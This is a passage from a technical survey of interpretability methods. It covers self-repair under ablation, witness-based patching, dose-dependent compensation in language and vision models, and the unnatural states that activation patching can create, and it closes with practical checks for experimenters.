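| Removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop, intact model | 0.665 |
| Removing each head after the primary heads are gone | 0.758 |
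| Gradients after the primary heads are gone | 0.767 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The result depends on which heads the experimenter removes first. Sixteen other sets of three heads, chosen to be at similar depths and to cause similar damage when removed, gave an average AUC of only 0.40.

A further experiment tested whether the selected heads are responsible for the repair. After removing the name movers, the researchers froze the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. Freezing them lowered the logit difference by another 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. The list of documented backups may therefore be incomplete.

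The method only works if the experimenter already knows the primary heads. It also ignores the direction of an effect. L11H2 becomes helpful when the name movers are removed, but its effect shrinks in size from 0.36 to 0.24. It would get a negative score and drop down the ranking if judged on the logit difference alone.

Results outside the documented circuit were weaker. The score correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on other groups of heads, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In all eight other language models, the selected heads improved a circuit more than random heads did. In five of the eight, they also improved it more than the remaining induction heads, which were the next most obvious choice.

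A high removal score doesn't guarantee the best circuit. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers compared how a circuit and the full model responded to losing the name movers. Adding the selected heads to the circuit reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, although the effect of removing those heads on the model's output was less like what backup heads would do.

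### Pinning possible backups

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a method that does not require a known primary set. The method uses an idea from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so removing her throw would not change the outcome. It would change the outcome if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

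The components held fixed are called witnesses. With M as the mediator and W as the witnesses, the noising effect becomes

Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

The first term is the clean run. In the second, M takes its corrupted value while the witnesses keep their clean values. If f is a witness in either toy mechanism, removing x has an effect of 3 instead of 0.

On the IOI task, ordinary noising gave the backup name movers a larger effect (0.74) than the primary ones (0.14). Including witnesses reversed the order, giving 1.16 for the primaries and 0.60 for the backups.

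Pinning every later component would leave only the direct effect, so heads that work through other heads, such as the duplicate-token heads, would appear to do nothing. Because nobody knows in advance which components to pin, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues average over many random choices and call the result the witness-integrated set effect (WISE). Each draw divides the components into some to patch, some to pin and some to recompute freely. A draw may patch both a primary head and its backup, which exposes their joint effect, or it may pin the backup.

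Estimating this average for every head would take too many runs in a large model, so they developed a search method called JuntaLearner:

1. Give every head an adjustable score, starting at zero.
2. Add random noise to the scores and select the k highest-scoring heads to patch.
3. Pin a chosen fraction of the later heads, which can be zero.
4. Measure the effect of the patch, and use gradients to raise the scores of heads that make it larger.
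5. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets. For GPT-2 Small, k falls from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1.
6. Rank the heads by the gradients collected along the way, with a limit on how much any one step can count.

Starting with large sets helps to find heads that matter only together, and the smaller sets then separate the important members from the rest.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in each of three language models. In the table, "removal" is the share of the behaviour lost when they patch the circuit, and "faithfulness" is the share that remains when they patch everything else. "Specificity" is the removal score minus the average damage to other tasks. Each figure is averaged over circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits.

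| Method | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, a learned ranking | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely improves on noising heads one at a time. The first row shows a larger advantage, but some of it comes from selection, because the row reports the highest-scoring of 24 to 76 configurations for each model and task. The speed gain is clearer on Llama-3.1-8B, where training on the slowest task took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact noising. JuntaLearner was slower on the two smaller models.

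The versions that use one setting per model also pin no witnesses, so their results are evidence for patching heads in sets, not for pinning. Pinning all eligible witnesses lowered every score on GPT-2 Small and Llama, perhaps because it also blocked useful effects that pass through later heads. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved specificity but reduced removal and faithfulness. Only attention heads could be witnesses in these experiments, which excluded the late MLPs that provided much of the compensation in the 7-billion-parameter model.

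### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that a later component responds to the primary component in the same way with or without an ablation, rather than switching on as a backup when the primary fails. On this account, the amount of repair an experimenter sees depends on how much the ablation changes the primary component's output.

They measure this distance with pairs of prompts, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let a(x) and a(x′) be a component's activations on a prompt and its partner, m the midpoint between them, and v the value that the experimenter inserts. The dose is

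λ = 2(v − m) / [a(x) − a(x′)]

A dose of 1 leaves the activation as it was, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, a larger change than swapping in the partner's value. On the false statement the dose is +2, so the ablation strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. If the activations were 6 and 5.5, zeroing the neuron on the true statement would give a dose of −23. Replacing the activation with its average over many prompts usually gives a dose closer to zero, but the dose still varies from pair to pair.

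Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned language models whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons, the core, that accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. They then set the core to several doses and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed. To do this, they held the core at the chosen dose, replaced the direction's value with its value from the partner prompt, and measured how much the margin between the right and wrong answers dropped.

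For doses between −1 and 1, they describe the contribution with a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A direction with negative γ is called a counterweight and contributes more as the core's signal weakens, while one with positive γ passes the signal on. The slope was distinguishable from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B shows how this could look like self-repair. As the dose falls from 1 to 0 to −1, the neuron's fitted contribution rises steadily from −0.94 to −0.22 to 0.51. The neuron was already working against the answer at a dose of 1, but an experimenter who saw only the first and last values might conclude that an inactive backup had taken over.

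Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and 1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance at −½ and ½, depending on the model. Changes in the final normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked. The size of the slope correlated (0.73) with how closely the core's output weights matched the later direction's input weights, which suggests that the slope reflects the network's wiring.

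When the test was repeated on GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, with L9H6 and L9H9 as the core, seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers fitted the straight-line description, all with negative slopes. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, seven times the next steepest. L10H2's slope was −0.084.

These results are good evidence that compensation can be gradual and that part of it comes from releasing existing opposition, but they don't show that this explains all self-repair. For example, f = −x and f = u − x, where u is the intact value of x, have the same slope: both rise by 1 when x falls by 1. Only their intact values distinguish them, because the first opposes x in the intact run, while the second is a backup that writes nothing until x changes. L10H2 has a negative slope, but its noising effect in the intact model is slightly positive, which fits a backup better than an eraser.

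The lines also describe averages over hundreds of prompts, so if a backup switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each prompt, its average contribution could still rise smoothly. Plotting the response for individual prompts would help to show whether this happened. The held-out doses also lie between the fitted ones, where interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the results better than the straight line did. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not rule out other smooth curves.

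### Evidence from image encoders

All of these experiments used language models that generate text, and there is less evidence for encoders. In CLIP, ablating a layer's neurons did less damage than averaging their second-order effects, but differences between the two ablations could explain some of that gap.

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) ran a larger test on image classifiers, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. MambaVision combines attention with Mamba blocks, which process the image tokens as a sequence. They ablated each block by replacing its output with the average output over a set of images. As a control, they made a change of exactly the same size by shuffling the ablation's changes among the block's channels. If the ablation does more damage than the control, the damage depends on the content of the block's output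 as well as the size of the change.

In MambaVision, removing one block lowered accuracy by only 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points on average, and the control ablations lowered it by nearly as much. In the smallest version, the average difference between real and control ablations was at most about 0.04 points. The test did detect content in DeiT-Small, an attention-only encoder, where some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls.

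Removing all the Mamba blocks or all the attention blocks caused 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the single-block effects, far more than size-matched controls did. Kousar and Zia conclude that groups of blocks compensate for the loss of one member. For adjacent pairs, though, controls that preserved the alignment between the two disturbances reproduced most of the excess damage.

Excess joint damage can also arise when no later block responds. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 and two blocks each contribute 3 to that lead. Removing either block leaves a lead of 2, so the classification is still correct. Removing both makes the lead −1, so the classification is wrong. Judged by accuracy alone, the blocks look like backups for each other, although their contributions just add. To show compensation in the sense used here, an experimenter would have to record the later blocks'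 writes before and after the ablation.

Compensation can also happen after the encoder. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) describes experiments that blocked attention in the last 6, 12, 18 or 24 layers of a vision encoder that feeds the language model LLaVA 13B. The language model could still recover which part of an object each image region showed, but it needed more of its own layers when more encoder layers were blocked. A test based only on the final answer could therefore underestimate what the encoder's attention layers normally do.

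### Dividing an effect among layers that respond

Compensation changes how a total effect divides among layers, even when every sum is exact. The table uses the earlier toy mechanisms with u = 3. Each component's contribution is the drop in output when the experimenter sets that component to zero.

| Measurement | Self-repair: x | Self-repair: f | Erasure: x | Erasure: f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution in the intact run | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
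| Each component removed alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| x removed first, then f | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| f removed first, then x | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

With self-repair, removing x first assigns the whole output to f, although f wrote nothing in the intact run. With erasure, the same order assigns zero to both components, although each wrote something that cancelled the other's output. The contributions in the last two rows add up to the total effect, but some of them describe how a component behaves in a network the experimenter has already changed.

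McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility belongs to the layer that had the effect in the intact network or to the components that compensate after its removal. The answer depends on how the shares will be used. Direct contributions describe how the intact network assembled its output, while total effects measure how the output would change if a layer were removed. For example, a layer in a residual encoder might have a direct contribution of 3 and a total effect of 1. Reporting both figures, along with the later writes that account for the difference, avoids making the layer seem unimportant or overstating the damage from removing it.

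## Replacement values the network would never produce

A patch can create a state that no input would produce, and later components still respond to it. Suppose that on every input one of two units, m and b, is 1 and the other is 0, and that a later unit computes ReLU(m + b − 1). In ordinary runs the later unit is always 0. If (m, b) is (1, 0) in the source run and (0, 1) in the target run, patching m from the source run into the target run creates (1, 1), and the later unit outputs 1. Each value comes from an ordinary run, but the two never occur together, so the patch has an effect through a unit that is otherwise inactive.

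### How common such states are

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues prove that patching single units is guaranteed to give natural states only if every combination of the units' natural values is itself natural. An experimenter can build any such combination by patching one unit at a time, each from a run where it has the desired value. If no patch leaves the set of natural states, that set must contain every combination. When the natural states form a disk of radius 1 centred on the origin, for example, patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk, about 1.41 from its centre.

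The fully connected encoder has the same problem. With 11 input features, the states of its first hidden layer form a surface of at most 11 dimensions inside a 256-dimensional space. A set containing every combination of the units' values would have one dimension for each unit that varies. If at least 12 of the 256 units vary, some patches must therefore create states that no input could produce.

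Patching the whole layer avoids creating a state the network would never produce, because the source input produced the entire state. In a residual encoder, patching only what one block adds to the residual stream, or only one token's state, still mixes values from two inputs. Using similar inputs reduces both this mismatch and interactions.

### Zero, mean, noise and resampled values

The replacement value also matters. Experimenters mostly choose among four methods, each with its own assumption.

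| Method | What the experimenter does | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Sets the activation to 0 | Zero means "no information" |
| Mean | Inserts the activation's average over many inputs | Later layers treat the average as neutral |
| Gaussian noise | Adds random noise to the input embeddings, then restores clean activations one at a time | The noise removes the relevant information and does little else |
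| Resampling | Inserts the activation from another input | The other input differs in the right respect, and its value fits the rest of the target run |

Suppose a unit varies between 9 and 11, with an average of 10, and the network adds it to the output. On an input where the unit is 11, setting it to zero lowers the output by 11, inserting the mean lowers it by 1, and inserting a value of 9 from another input lowers it by 2. Most of the zeroing effect comes from a constant that is the same for every input. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. (In a ReLU encoder, zero is at least a value that a single unit takes whenever it is off.)

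The mean can also be unnatural. If a pair of units is always (1, 0) or (0, 1), its average may be (0.5, 0.5), which never occurs. Gaussian noise makes the surrounding run unnatural, even though the restored activation is natural. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend resampling, partly because it tends to create less unusual states.

### Whether the choice changes the result

Meng and colleagues' causal tracing used noise three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this noise with swapping the important word for a similar one. For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts and used each prompt in turn as the clean and the corrupted input. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the comparison showed that the model could still give the right answer with only slightly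 less noise than Meng and colleagues had used. A patch then has little left to restore, so the result depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of noise level.

Changing one property of a photograph is harder than replacing a word. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) used pairs of images that differ in one labelled property, such as a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. They asked the vision-language models BLIP and LLaVA to choose between two descriptions, and patched activations between the runs on the two images.

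The image pairs pointed to the early and middle MLP layers, while Gaussian noise pointed only to the last one. In BLIP, noise also did not clearly identify any attention layers. Using the image generator Stable Diffusion to alter one property of a photograph gave results that closely resembled those from the image pairs.

This is good evidence that the corruption method can change which layers look important, but weaker evidence that the image pairs give the right answer. Golovanevsky and colleagues support the image-pair results partly by noting that earlier studies of language models also found middle layers important, but a vision-language model need not work the same way. The two methods also measure different things, since noise disturbs everything in the image and a matched pair changes mainly one property. Even the pairs aren't perfectly matched, because the backgrounds of two photographs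 can differ and Stable Diffusion sometimes adds errors such as extra fingers.

### A misleading direction in two dimensions

Even with well-matched inputs, patching a direction can create an unnatural state. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a direction can appear to carry information through a layer that contributes nothing. In a slightly rearranged version of their example, a layer has two units, d and s, and a skip connection carries the input x around it:

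d = x

s = 0

Y = x + 2s

The unit d varies with the input, but nothing later uses it. The unit s would affect the output, but it is 0 on every input. The layer therefore contributes nothing, and Y = x.

Let x be 1 in the target run and 5 in the source run, so that the layer's states are (1, 0) and (5, 0). Now patch the direction halfway between the two units, v = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the states is (4, 0), and its component along v is 4/√2, so the patched state is

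(1, 0) + (4/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 0) + (2, 2) = (3, 2)

The output becomes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, exactly as in the source run.

| Patch | State (d, s) | Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 |
| d only | (5, 0) | 1 |
| s only | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both units | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Halfway direction | (3, 2) | 5 |

The runs differ only along d, but only s affects the output Y. Patching along the direction halfway between d and s turns part of the difference in d into a change in s, which is otherwise never active. This does change Y, but it doesn't show how the network normally computes Y.

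### The same effect in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in the IOI task, where the S-inhibition heads pass information to the name movers about which name position to avoid. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, but earlier work had found that it contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden units and outputs a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state have no effect on its output.

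The prompts in each pair differed only in the order of the two names. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then removed the part of each direction that later computation doesn't use. For the residual stream, they had to approximate this part by treating only what the name movers' queries can read as used. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

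| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Direction without its unused part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Unused part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, removing the unused part makes little difference, and patching the whole state has a similar effect. In the MLP, removing the unused part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole state slightly favours the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

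Many MLPs that lie between two communicating components probably have two relevant kinds of direction in their hidden units. The signal in the residual stream also reaches these units, where it usually remains detectable in directions the MLP's output ignores. Other directions could write the same signal back to the stream, even if they normally don't.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may well include a part those layers don't use. They see the results as simply facts about how the network represents information.

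Wu and colleagues also argue that the test of removing the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output can reject a correct direction. In Makelov and colleagues' original example, a third unit, c, carries x inside the same layer, and the output is 2s + c. Patching c is obviously right, but when Wu and colleagues remove that part of its direction, only 20% of the effect remains.

That figure depends on a scaling choice. Removing the unused part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), whose length is about 0.45, but a directional patch requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling the vector to that length restores the full effect and closes the gap, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would widen it.

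The example does reveal a different weakness in the test, which is that the misleading direction would pass as well. Only one direction in this three-unit layer affects the output, so removing the unused part of the misleading direction and rescaling turns it into that direction. The test is more useful when the real signal bypasses the patched component, as in the two-unit example and, apparently, in GPT-2 Small's MLP.

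Another objection is that the effect is small. Patching the MLP direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but changed only 4.2% of the answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. However, the logit difference here averaged about 3.5, so the reduction was roughly 1.6 logits. In a circuit where several heads jointly produce the answer, that would look like a substantial contribution.

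Their criticism of another experiment is stronger. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction to change each fact and tested it on the same pair of facts, so the direction may have learned only to produce one particular answer.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) is the conference version of the original paper. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both this version and the reply. It keeps the term "illusion" but says the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. It recommends searching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking more than the final output.

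The two groups now disagree less about the measurements than about how to describe them. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching in the residual stream changed about 70% of the answers and patching in the MLP changed 4%, and they too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. Makelov and colleagues accept that one could describe the MLP as containing two signals that cancel. In the two-unit example, patching along (1, 1)/√2 raises Y by 4, and patching along (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 4. The best reason to doubt that the MLP learned two such signals is that a similar direction exists even in an MLP with random weights.

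### When an unnatural state matters

Grant and colleagues use the earth mover's distance to measure how far patched states are from natural ones. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one set have to move to match another set. If the natural states are 0 and 2 and the patched states are 1 and 3, the distance is 1. Two sets of natural states also differ somewhat by chance, so the researchers use the distance between such sets as a baseline.

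Tests on language models covered three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and patching a subspace found by distributed alignment search. All three produced states farther from the natural ones than the baseline.

A patched activation can be far from any the network would produce without making the result wrong. If a patch changes h by an amount v and the next layer multiplies by a matrix W, the change doesn't affect that layer's output whenever Wv = 0, because W(h + v) = Wh. Changing d in the two-unit example is harmless in this sense, however large the change. But a change that has no effect on the final output could still invalidate a claim about what happens in an intermediate layer.

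Grant and colleagues use a small network to show how a patch can do harm. Four activations feed three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if any of these units is positive, and B otherwise. Each answer has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the patch adds this difference to a B state.

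| State | h | u | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |
| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | A |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| First B state, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | A |
| Average of the A states | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | B |

The patch changes the answer to A, as the experimenter intended, but only by activating u₃, which is zero in every natural state. Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest point between natural A states. This returns the answer to B (last row of the table), and they conclude that the original effect came from the unnatural state. But the state in the last row isn't natural either, and the network gives the wrong answer for the average of two A states. Moving a state closer to natural ones, or replacing it with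 their mean, doesn't guarantee that the network will process it like a natural state.

The same patch can have other effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a third answer, C, has the score u₃ + c − 1, where c depends on the context. For the natural states in the table, C wins only if c exceeds 1.25, but after the patch it wins whenever c exceeds 0.75. An experimenter who tested the patch only at c = 0.5 would see the expected answer, A, and miss that the answer changes to C at c = 1.

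### Training patches to stay closer to natural states

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem by adding a penalty to distributed alignment search. Suppose a patch should produce a state that represents "red" and "square". The penalty grows as the patched state moves away from the average of natural states that represent both. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small penalties brought patched states closer to natural ones without reducing how often patches gave the intended answer.

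They then used a version of the penalty in place of the usual training objective, on artificial data with ten classes. The earth mover's distance along the two relevant features fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions trained this way also worked better on classes left out of the search. Across 30 training runs, a larger distance predicted lower accuracy on unseen classes and accounted for 73% of the variance. But those runs used three different training objectives, which could explain part of the relationship.

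The method requires natural examples of each intended combination. It also pulls states toward averages, which can themselves be unnatural. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance from natural states reduces the risk of activating otherwise unused computation but doesn't eliminate it.

### Checks

These results support four checks, which catch different problems.

1. **Match the inputs.** Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between inputs when exploring, and a wide range of inputs when testing a proposed circuit. The changed input should also be plausible. If an experimenter adds a doctorate to a 12-year-old's census record, the run is unnatural before any patching begins.

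2. **Patch in both directions.** The two patches create different mixed states, so an artefact may appear in only one of them. This check does not detect the misleading direction in the two-unit example, however. Patching from x = 1 into x = 5 gives the state (3, −2) and the output 1, so the patch seems to work both ways.

3. **Compare patched states with natural ones.** The experimenter can measure distances and look for later units that are active only in patched runs. In the two-unit example, s is 2 after the patch but 0 on every input. In a ReLU encoder with 448 hidden units, checking every unit takes little computation.

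4. **Run control patches.** Useful controls include the whole component, the direction without its unused part, and a random direction of the same size. A learned direction also needs testing on inputs that played no part in the search. In the two-unit example, patching the whole layer leaves Y at 1, while patching the direction raises it to 5. Such a gap isn't proof of an artefact, because ordinary effects within a component can also cancel, but it does mean that the experimenter should find out which later units respond.
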